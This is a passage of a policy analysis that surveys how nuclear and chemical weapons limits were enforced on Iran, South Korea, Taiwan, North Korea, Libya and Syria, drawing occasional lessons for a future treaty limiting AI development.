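American and Iranian negotiators met again in Geneva on 26 February 2026. They reached no agreement, but an Omani official announced technical talks for the following week, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked. The opening strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, and many senior officials and commanders, as ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports.

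The war had aims well beyond uranium. The Jerusalem Post reported in July that Trump had by then backed away from demands for unconditional surrender, regime change, a ban on ballistic missiles and an end to Iranian funding for armed groups abroad. Much of the bombing, including strikes on about 2,600 missile-related targets, served those aims. The war is therefore a poor test of how far states will go to enforce a nuclear limit alone. The wider aims also weakened the coercion, because a government that expects its enemies to overthrow it gains little by giving up uranium.

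This time the enforcers suffered heavy losses. Iran attacked Israel, US bases and Gulf states, where its targets included data centres, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil. Iranian strikes killed 26 people in Israel and hit at least 228 buildings and items of equipment on American bases in the region. An Iranian naval commander quoted in Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) said five or six vessels a day passed through the strait in December, compared with more than 3,600 a month before the war. If the commander was right, traffic had fallen by about 95 per cent.

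Al-Monitor's *US signals progress in Iran talks to avert flare-up* (2026) describes American voters' anger over the conflict and soaring fuel prices shortly before the November midterm elections, in which Trump's party was trying to keep control of Congress.

### The civilian cost

Counts of the dead in Iran vary widely. For the 2026 war alone, the UN's humanitarian office gives 3,375 and Hengaw, a Kurdish human rights group, gives 7,650. An Iranian official put the total for both wars at nearly 7,200, including 623 children, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* (2026). A day earlier, Press TV had reported a lower count of at least 428 children from the head of the Iranian Red Crescent, in *428 children killed in US, Israeli attacks on Iran* (2026). Israel also fought a linked campaign in Lebanon, where the health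 ministry counts 4,386 dead.

The deadliest known strike on civilians hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. In March, Turse (2026) wrote in *Pentagon Report* that the US military had fired the missile because of a "targeting error", and put the death toll at 175 or more. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found that at least 156 people had died, most of them children, and concluded that the United States had aimed a Tomahawk cruise missile at the school, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The mission also examined a strike on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd that killed 22 people.

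The UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that US forces had committed war crimes, a lower standard than a criminal court requires. It also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity for killing protesters across the country, as Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports. Many of the Iranians who suffered from the bombing had no say over the nuclear programme, and some had risked their lives opposing the government that ran it.

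### The June memorandum and the stalemate after it

Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire in April, and on 17 June Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Iran reaffirmed that it would never acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to resolve what would happen to its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end all its sanctions. The two sides left enrichment itself to a final agreement, which they had sixty days to reach. Analysts told Hussain (2026), in *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one*, that this was the familiar trade of nuclear limits for sanctions relief.

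Fighting resumed within two weeks, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and struck back. The sixty days ran out on 17 August without a deal. By early December the strait was still closed, the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and the two sides were still exchanging occasional strikes. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the memorandum remained an "available basis" for talks.

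The inspectors have made no more progress than the negotiators. In June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. It has been unable to verify any of that stock since. Iran has not readmitted inspectors to any of the bombed sites. In the autumn quarter of 2026 they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The agency told its members in November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

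Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has ever seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

In September 2026 the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against and can veto any penalty, so the referral is unlikely to lead to new sanctions. In response, Iran's foreign ministry blamed the American and Israeli attacks for the inspectors' loss of access, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors did lose access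 after the attacks, but Grossi has said that no technical obstacle now keeps them away.

### Whether force worked

The best evidence that force worked is the state of the plants. *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, uses satellite images from the weeks after the June 2025 strikes to show extensive damage at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan and no serious attempt to rebuild. It also stresses the loss of the scientists, whose practical skill is hard to recover from manuals. A year later, officials told The Jerusalem Post that only a fraction of Iran's roughly 20,000 centrifuges had survived. There is no public sign that Iran has built a bomb. In Scientific American's *U.S.'s and Israel's war with Iran leaves uranium stockpiles uncertain*, the non-proliferation expert Ian Stewart suggests that fear of another attack may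 have discouraged Iran's leaders from rebuilding quickly.

Critics answer that the strikes removed the one working safeguard, international inspection. Before June 2025 Iran could have produced weapons-grade uranium within days, but inspectors would have detected the attempt. Iran now has far fewer centrifuges, but nobody outside the country can be sure what it is doing with them. The Arms Control Association warned in July 2025 that if Iran had already moved uranium and advanced centrifuges to a small secret site, its breakout time could be only weeks.

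The uranium fits in small canisters that are fairly easy to move. Copies of a trained model would be even easier to hide, and a strike on a data centre would probably end any inspections that might have traced them.

Whether the attacks made Iran want a bomb more is harder to judge. Its leaders have an obvious motive, since being close to a weapon did not protect them in two wars. After the first war, Pezeshkian asked how Iran could be sure that Israel would not attack again during talks, and in February 2026 Israel did, alongside the United States. US intelligence reported in 2025 that Khamenei had not ordered a weapon, but he is dead, and his successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, may decide differently. Still, the June memorandum repeated Iran's promise not to build one, and no government has published evidence that Iran has decided to break it.

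On the record so far, the 2015 deal did more to contain Iran's nuclear programme than force has. It capped Iran's enriched uranium for three and a half years under inspection, and failed only after the United States left. The Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 did more physical damage, but both states were bombing Iran again eight and a half months later. Defenders of force can fairly reply that the deal's limits would eventually have expired, and that Iran had long since exceeded them by 2025, when the choice was between bombing and a new agreement that might never have come.

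Even the most determined enforcers did not send ground troops to seize Iran's uranium, the step most likely to settle the question of what happens to it. Trump has said publicly that he does not want to send the large force needed to do that or to destroy Pickaxe Mountain, an unfinished site near Natanz that may be too deep for American bombs. According to The Jerusalem Post's sources, Iran now has ways to reach the uranium under the rubble.

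## North Korea, Taiwan, South Korea and Libya: who gives up a bomb programme under pressure

The United States had more success with South Korea and Taiwan than with Iran. Both gave up work towards a bomb in the 1970s and 1980s, without the use of force, after Washington threatened their nuclear supplies and their good relations with the United States. They relied on the United States for their security, whereas Iran's government has not done so since 1979.

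### South Korea

Park Chung-hee, South Korea's military ruler, wanted a bomb because he doubted that American troops would stay. In 1970 President Nixon decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 there. By 1974 US officials had a report that Park had told his scientists to build bombs by 1977, according to *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified documents. Park was also negotiating to buy a French reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. A US official calculated that a year of continuous running would yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

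In July 1975 two White House aides, Jan Lodal and David Elliott, suggested to the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, that Washington could warn Seoul it might lose American nuclear assistance over the plant, in particular a loan for its second US-built reactor (*Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*). A government paper published by the National Security Archive put the loan at $132 million, with another $117 million in credits and guarantees. Lodal and Elliott expected the warning to delay the plant but were pessimistic about the longer term, since South Korea's reasons for wanting a bomb would remain.

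South Korea refused at first. Its acting foreign minister argued that the plant was for research and that Japan was doing the same. That November, two senior State Department officials told Kissinger that Seoul still planned to go ahead (Habib and Lord, 1975, *Korean Reprocessing*). The United States then threatened to break the alliance itself, according to *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb*.

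Washington also tried to persuade South Korea's suppliers to help. Canada used its sale of a power reactor to press South Korea to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it did in April 1975. France did not object to losing the reprocessing contract if somebody repaid its company's costs of about $4 million. Park ended the French negotiations in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December, according to a CIA report described in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

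Threatening to end the alliance was risky because Park wanted a bomb out of fear of losing American protection. If he had been sure that the Americans would leave anyway, he would have had little reason to obey them. The United States needed to pair the threat with a promise to stay, which came later. Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power in 1980 and needed American support, scrapped what remained of the programme. In 1981 the Reagan administration pledged to keep its troop levels in return for civilian-only research, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023).

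### Taiwan

Taiwan took longer to stop. Its leaders had similar doubts about American protection, because Nixon was seeking better relations with Beijing. In 1972, US intelligence agencies judged that Taiwan meant to develop the ability to make and test a bomb, and that a research reactor bought from Canada could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year.

In 1973, 1976, 1977 and 1978, Taiwanese officials promised to stop suspect work, and each time the Americans later found reasons to doubt them. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) documents the exchanges. In 1977 an inspector found an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that international safeguards did not cover. Washington told Taiwan to suspend the reactor, send its plutonium to the United States and drop any research that American officials judged useful for a bomb. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, gave way.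 When US experts found signs of secret enrichment work the next year, he complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

Chiang tolerated American pressure because Taiwan depended on the United States for nuclear cooperation and protection. A 1978 US law allowed the president to cut off nuclear exports to a country that broke its safeguards. But the pressure did not end the programme. In January 1988 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, fled to the United States. He had been informing the CIA about the secret work, according to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. American officials then visited the institute and found a shielded room for handling radioactive material, which broke Taiwan's earlier promises. They made Taiwan dismantle the room and shut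 the reactor.

The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) explains that Taiwan wanted to be able to build a bomb within a few months, too quickly for China or the United States to react. So even a state with strong reasons to comply kept moving towards a bomb for more than a decade. The United States caught it because it had inspectors inside the laboratories and a spy near the top of the programme.

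### Why the sanctions people see usually fail

South Korea and Taiwan gave up their bomb programmes under US pressure, but most states that the United States has punished for seeking a bomb have not. In his 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller found that once a weapons programme was under way, US sanctions ended it in only 3 of 22 cases. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) debate the book in a set of reviews.

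Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that this figure understates the success of sanctions. He combined a statistical analysis of countries around the world between 1950 and 2000, a new dataset of US sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made sanctions against would-be nuclear states far more credible, and from then on any leader considering a bomb had to expect them. States that relied on the United States for trade, aid or troops had a lot to lose, so they did not start weapons programmes. The only governments that still tried were isolated ones with little to lose, and those were the ones Washington ended up punishing.

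Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, explains the exceptions with the same reasoning. South Korea and Taiwan had begun their programmes before Congress passed the laws, so they had not expected the penalty. Sanctions can also change a government's mind when they are much heavier than it expected, as the multilateral sanctions against Iraq and Iran were.

Other changes in the same decade complicate Miller's argument. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and a few years later the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to restrict sales. Miller found that dependence on the United States mattered after 1976 whether or not a state had joined the treaty. That answers part of the objection well, though the treaty may have made sanctions easier to justify against members and non-members alike. Andrew Coe, another reviewer, thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which restrained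 its own allies over the same period.

Coe also disputes Miller's finding that rewards work less well than sanctions. France and Pakistan both took American benefits and continued their bomb programmes, but Coe argues that they expected to receive the benefits whatever they did, which would mean that nobody had properly tested rewards.

Another state's dependence gives an enforcer leverage only while the enforcer is willing to use it. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and stopped pressing it hard over its bomb programme. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* reaches a similar conclusion to Miller's about states with fewer ways to retaliate. It concludes that leaders are most likely to give up enrichment and reprocessing when they regard their relationship with the United States as vital and believe the technology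 would endanger it. A civilian nuclear industry can add to the enforcer's leverage. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that states with nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek weapons, partly because outsiders watch them more closely and partly because sanctions can hurt them more.

A country whose AI industry runs on imported chips might be in much the same position, since its suppliers would know roughly how many chips it had and could refuse to sell it more. An AI limit would probably be easiest to enforce against American allies that import their chips. China does not rely on American protection, so threatening to withdraw it, as the United States did with Park, would have no effect.

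### North Korea and the crisis of 1994

North Korea was far poorer than South Korea, but it had designed its nuclear programme to need little that foreigners could withhold. Its engineers built a reactor at Yongbyon that ran on natural uranium and needed no heavy water. In *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*, Miller and Narang (2018) trace what followed and ask why most academic theories had expected the country to fail.

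North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors soon concluded that it had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. When they asked to see suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal during talks with the United States.

In the spring of 1994 North Korea began unloading used fuel from the reactor, which would let it extract more plutonium. The United States sent Patriot missile batteries to South Korea, proposed a UN arms embargo and seriously considered bombing Yongbyon. The defence secretary, William Perry, said publicly that a strike was possible if diplomacy and sanctions failed. Both Koreas were preparing for war when Jimmy Carter, the former US president, flew to Pyongyang in June and came back with the outline of a deal.

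Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea froze its plants at Yongbyon, accepted inspections and stayed in the treaty. The United States agreed to supply fuel oil, help the North acquire two power reactors of a different type, and move towards lifting sanctions and opening normal relations.

The freeze on plutonium lasted eight years, and Miller and Narang count it among the greatest restraints anyone achieved on the programme. Both sides undermined it. Partly because of opposition in Congress, Washington delivered oil late, fell behind on the reactors and lifted few sanctions. North Korea bought enrichment technology from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer. The American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, whom Miller and Narang quote, thinks the two governments misunderstood each other from the start, because Washington saw an arms control agreement while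 Pyongyang cared most about the promise of normal relations.

In October 2002 George W. Bush's administration accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and soon cut off oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The explosion measured less than a kiloton, so the device probably did not work properly. A test in September 2017 was well over a hundred times as powerful.

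### Why the United States did not attack

The usual explanation for why North Korea was safe from attack while it built a bomb is that Seoul, about 50 kilometres from the border, lies within range of its artillery. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue for this view. Miller and Narang accept that the threat made American leaders cautious but do not think it is a sufficient explanation. Iraq and Iran could also hit American allies, yet neither had built a weapon. The United States has since attacked Iran twice, knowing that Iran could strike back at Israel and at American bases.

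China's support also protected North Korea, and by the time the United States discovered the enrichment programme in 2002, American officials feared that the North already had enough plutonium for several bombs. An attack would have put Seoul at risk in 1994, but by 2002 it might have started a nuclear war.

North Korea's leaders seem to have taken the American threat seriously. According to defectors, Kim Jong Il, who then commanded the armed forces and later ruled the country, spent much of March 1993 in a bunker. He was apparently worried again in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, but continued the programme. The threat of force may have helped produce the 1994 deal, but only alongside the oil and the reactors.

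### Sanctions that came after the bomb

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme after the country's first nuclear test, so the Council was trying to compel North Korea to give up something it already had.

| Date | What North Korea did | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | First nuclear test | Resolution 1718 restricted trade in arms and luxury goods |
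| 2009 | Second nuclear test | Widened the arms embargo and tightened financial limits |
| August and September 2017 | Long-range missile tests and a sixth nuclear test | Banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, lead, seafood and textiles, and limited its oil imports |
| December 2017 | Another long-range missile test | Resolution 2397 capped refined fuel imports at 500,000 barrels a year and ordered other states to send North Korean workers home |

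China voted for all of these sanctions but made them much less effective. It had blocked sanctions during the crisis of 1993 and 1994, joined Russia in weakening the rules on cargo inspections in 2006, and greatly increased its trade with North Korea between 2006 and 2014. Chinese leaders did not want a nuclear-armed neighbour, but they were more afraid that the regime would collapse, sending refugees across the border and perhaps bringing American troops up to it.

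Russia's interests changed after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and began buying North Korean ammunition. In May 2022, Russia and China vetoed further sanctions over missile tests. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that had investigated breaches of the sanctions since 2009. Thirteen Security Council members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. The sanctions are still in force, but the UN no longer has independent investigators to report who is breaking them. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team later that year.

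Russia could end the UN panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea alone because the panel's mandate lapsed each year unless the Security Council renewed it. Under the snapback provision in the Iran nuclear deal, by contrast, sanctions returned unless the Council voted to stop them. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide whether its inspectors' mandate should lapse unless renewed or continue unless there is a vote to end it.

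Estimates of North Korea's arsenal range from 57 to 120 warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put it at about 60 in January 2026, ten more than a year earlier, according to the Seoul newspaper 메트로신문 (*北 핵탄두 1년 새 10개 늘어 60개 추정*, 2026). In August President Trump gave a figure of 57. The next day South Korea's defence minister told lawmakers that the usual estimate was 80 to 120 (CNA, *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads*, 2026).

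### Libya and the problem of assurance

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, announced that he was giving up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. He had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States for nine months, and in October they had stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts from the Khan network to Libya. American and British experts removed the nuclear equipment. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

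Bush presented Libya's decision to give up its bomb programme as a result of the invasion of Iraq. The invasion may well have frightened Gaddafi, but he had been trying to escape sanctions since the 1990s, and he did not have much of a programme to give up. Libya relied heavily on imported equipment, and Miller and Narang cite Braut-Hegghammer's finding that Gaddafi's state was too weak to supervise its own scientists.

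In March 2011, as Gaddafi's army moved against an uprising, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO aircraft bombed his forces for seven months, and in October rebels killed him.

Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry declared that the United States had used the 2003 bargain to disarm the country before attacking it. State media repeated the point after a nuclear test in January 2016, naming Saddam Hussein as well as Gaddafi. In 2018, Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed Libya as the model for North Korean disarmament. A senior North Korean official angrily rejected the comparison and threatened to call off a planned summit.

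Gaddafi's fall in Libya cannot explain why North Korea built the bomb, because North Korea had tested one five years earlier. It is a more plausible reason for keeping the bomb, and also a convenient argument for a government that probably had no intention of disarming.

Western governments bombed Libya to stop Gaddafi from crushing a revolt, not because he had given up his weapons, and the 2003 bargain did not oblige them to stay out. Many Libyans welcomed the help. But another dictator would hardly care about the reason for the bombing if a nuclear weapon would have prevented it. Miller and Narang conclude that the overthrow of two governments that had disarmed casts doubt on whether Washington can make such bargains with its adversaries at all.

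Some of the damage may be repairable. Miller (2019) recommends that the United States make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, and sometimes put the nuclear issue ahead of its other disputes with that state. That would help persuade a government that mainly wants trade, but would do less to persuade a ruler who fears being overthrown. Enforcers cannot credibly promise to ignore whatever he does to his own people for the next twenty years, and probably should not. South Korea never needed such a promise, because it wanted American troops to stay, and they are still there.

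## Syria's chemical weapons: a treaty enforced by threat, bargain and strikes

Two years after Gaddafi's death, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, who was also facing a revolt, agreed to give up his chemical weapons to avoid American air strikes. He handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some weapons, and his forces went on gassing their opponents for years. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and his successors have since helped inspectors find part of what he hid.

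The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to make, keep or use chemical weapons. It has 193 members, nearly every state in the world. A limit on AI development would probably start with less support, so Syria is a useful test of how far broad agreement helps with enforcement.

### The convention's own ladder

A new member has thirty days to declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency, check the declaration and watch the destruction. They also routinely visit civilian plants that handle dangerous chemicals. Routine inspections take place at sites that a government has declared, so inspectors are unlikely to find a secret store elsewhere.

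The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections to deal with secret stores. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, and the accused government may not refuse, though it can shield sensitive equipment if it offers other evidence of compliance. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a frivolous request, but only by a three-quarters majority within twelve hours. If a request proves abusive, the council must consider whether the accuser should pay towards the inspection.

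No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of cheating but never requested one there. An accuser may have to reveal how it knew where to look, and if the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim to be innocent. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called such a request "uncharted territory", and the Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent. Cheats probably do not worry much about a power that nobody has used in almost thirty years. An AI treaty might do better to give each member a yearly quota of short-notice inspections, so that using one would not amount to an accusation. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for declared missile sites under their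 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the penalties for noncompliance. If a member ignores the Executive Council's request to fix a compliance problem, the conference of all members can suspend that member's rights under the treaty. If a member seriously damages the treaty's purpose, the conference can recommend collective measures. In the most serious cases, the conference must take the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a penalty.

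### The red line and the votes that weakened it

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when its civil war began in 2011. In August 2012 President Obama told reporters that his red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He did not specify how many that meant or what he would do in response. By June 2013 the United States had concluded that Assad's forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, several times on a small scale, killing 100 to 150 people. Obama responded by promising the rebels more military help, and Assad faced few consequences for crossing the line in small steps.

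On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Obama prepared to strike Syria with cruise missiles and expected Britain and France to join. On 29 August, the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against military action. Prime Minister David Cameron had admitted during the debate that the Iraq war had poisoned public opinion.

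Two days later Obama announced that he would ask Congress for approval, although he believed he could act without it. A Senate committee backed him by 10 votes to 7, but press counts suggested that the House of Representatives would refuse. John Kerry, the secretary of state, tried to reassure doubters by saying that the strike would be "unbelievably small", but Assad could hear this too. Any government that needs its parliament's consent to enforce an AI limit would have the same difficulty, because promising voters a small operation also shows the violator how little it has to fear.

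### The bargain

On 9 September a reporter asked Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but was not about to do so. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, took up the idea the same day. Obama and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, had already discussed something similar, so the proposal was less accidental than it looked. On 14 September Syria joined the convention, and Kerry and Lavrov agreed a plan for removing the weapons. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* attributes Syria's consent to pressure from the United States and Russia and the wish to avoid air strikes.

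The OPCW's council and the Security Council both adopted the plan on 27 September. Syria had until the middle of 2014 to get rid of everything. Inspectors could visit any site that another OPCW member linked to the programme, unless the head of the OPCW thought the visit unwarranted. This gave them much of the access that a challenge inspection would have. In Resolution 2118, which passed unanimously, the Security Council promised measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force, if Syria broke the terms or anyone used chemical weapons there. But the Council would have to vote again before imposing any penalty, and Russia, Assad's ally, could veto it. Russia is unlikely to have accepted the resolution without that condition.

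The removal went well, considering that Syria was at war. The last of the declared chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014. An American ship, the Cape Ray, neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed most of the rest. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), all the chemicals removed in 2014 have since been destroyed, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

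### Attacks after disarmament

In the spring of 2014, while the chemicals were still being shipped out of Syria, government helicopters began dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns. Chlorine has many ordinary uses, such as purifying water, so the convention lets a state own it but not use it as a weapon. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* takes the attacks as evidence that a regime can still wage chemical warfare after giving up its traditional agents. In 2015 the Security Council condemned the use of chlorine as a weapon but imposed no penalty. When Western members proposed sanctions in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them.

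That April, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, so Syria had either hidden some of its stock or made more. President Trump ordered a strike three days after the attack. Washington warned the Russians at the air base that the attacking aircraft had used, and American ships then fired 59 cruise missiles at it. Syrian aircraft were soon flying from the base again.

A year later a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on an apartment building in Douma, one of the last rebel-held towns near Damascus. The attack killed about 43 people and injured more than 500, according to Greengarden. On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites linked to the chemical programme. The three countries took care to avoid Russian forces and lost no aircraft.

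These strikes demanded little of the states that carried them out, but it is hard to tell whether they deterred anyone. The first did not prevent the chemical attack on Douma. After the second, the United States reported only one more chemical attack, with chlorine in May 2019, but Assad also had less use for gas by then. The rebels in Douma gave up the town within days of the attack, and his army had already retaken most of their other strongholds. The Security Council approved neither strike, and many lawyers considered both illegal.

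### The fight over who was to blame

Almost every government condemned chemical weapons, so Assad's defenders had to dispute the facts. In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, set up a joint body of the UN and the OPCW to identify who was behind the attacks. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and Islamic State for two that used mustard agent. In October 2017, two days before the body was due to report on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate. The report blamed the government. Russia cast two more vetoes in November, and the mandate lapsed. The mandate of the panel on North Korea also lapsed seven years later.

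The OPCW's members then bypassed the veto by acting through their own organisation, where no state has one and such decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast. At a special session in June 2018, they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify the perpetrators in Syria. In 2020 the team set up to do this found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

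The Executive Council gave Syria ninety days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the questions about its declaration, but Syria did neither. On 21 April 2021 the conference suspended some of Syria's treaty rights, which it had never done to a member before, as Newsday notes. Syria could no longer vote, stand for the Executive Council or hold office in the OPCW, according to the Oman Observer. Assad had already survived ten years of civil war and heavy Western sanctions, so the penalty probably mattered little to him. It also came more than seven years after the first chlorine attacks.

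### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

The new government, led by Ahmed al-Sharaa, has opened sites to the OPCW and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that, besides the 26 sites Syria had declared, more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. Inspectors had visited over 20 by then. They had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. Syria's envoy to the OPCW said more than 70 munitions had been found in total, along with ingredients for sarin, according to Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta.

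In June Syria declared another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to the transcript of a September Security Council meeting (United Nations (2026), *The situation in the Middle East*). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions they had seen destroyed since 2014. By then the OPCW had restored Syria's voting rights, citing a "change in circumstances" (Taha (2026), *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). In early November inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, the Syrian state news agency reported (Ibrahim (2026), *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

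Nobody knows how much of Syria's chemical arsenal is left. The OPCW has raised 26 problems with Syria's declaration since 2014, and 19 are still open, some of them involving large quantities of agent and munitions. In January 2026 inspectors learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army is investigating. Just after Assad fell, Israel bombed several known chemical weapons sites to keep their contents from "the hands of radicals", as its foreign minister put it. The strikes may have removed a danger, but they also made the search harder. Flatoff quotes the Syrian envoy as doubting that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible.

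Russia welcomed the return of Syria's rights but told the Security Council in September that the OPCW had not proved that the weapons belonged to Assad's government, since armed groups had held much of the country during the war. That is a fair reason to want evidence for each site, but it does not explain the OPCW's findings as a whole, which also draw on government documents and interviews with Syria's own chemical weapons experts.

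### Two readings of 2013

Obama later said he was proud of calling off the strike. One argument for his decision is that a threat many people doubted got Syria to give up most of a large arsenal without a strike. Critics, including his former defence secretary Leon Panetta, thought the retreat damaged American credibility. Assad kept part of his arsenal, learned that he could get away with using gas, and went on using it.

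The evidence on the weapons themselves favours Obama's decision to accept a deal instead of striking. A strike would not have removed them. Planners avoid bombing stores of nerve agent because the blast may spread it, and the missiles were meant to punish Assad. The deal got rid of about 1,300 tonnes, some of which Islamic State might otherwise have captured. What inspectors have found since 2024 looks small by comparison, although they have yet to visit most of the suspected sites and will never recover what others bombed or stole.

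Assad yielded to a doubtful threat because he was fighting for survival, and even a limited American attack might have helped the rebels, so a modest chance of one was worth avoiding. He also gave up little, since he could hide some sarin and use chlorine instead. And he had better assurance than Saddam Hussein ever got that he could disarm and stay in power. Washington still wanted him gone, but it did not make his departure a condition of the deal, Russia backed him, and the disarmament plan needed his government's cooperation. A state told to give up its large data centres might accept for similar reasons, especially if it had already copied its best models somewhere else.

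The critics have a stronger case about what followed. The threat of force lapsed once the chemicals were gone, and Assad's forces used chlorine for three years before anyone struck them. Bombing in 2013 might not have stopped them either, since the 2017 strike did not. The worse mistake was probably having no response ready for the first breach of the deal. Assad had good reason to draw conclusions from 2013, but it is less clear that other governments did, because a general reputation for resolve seems to matter little.

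### Why a broad norm did not supply the will

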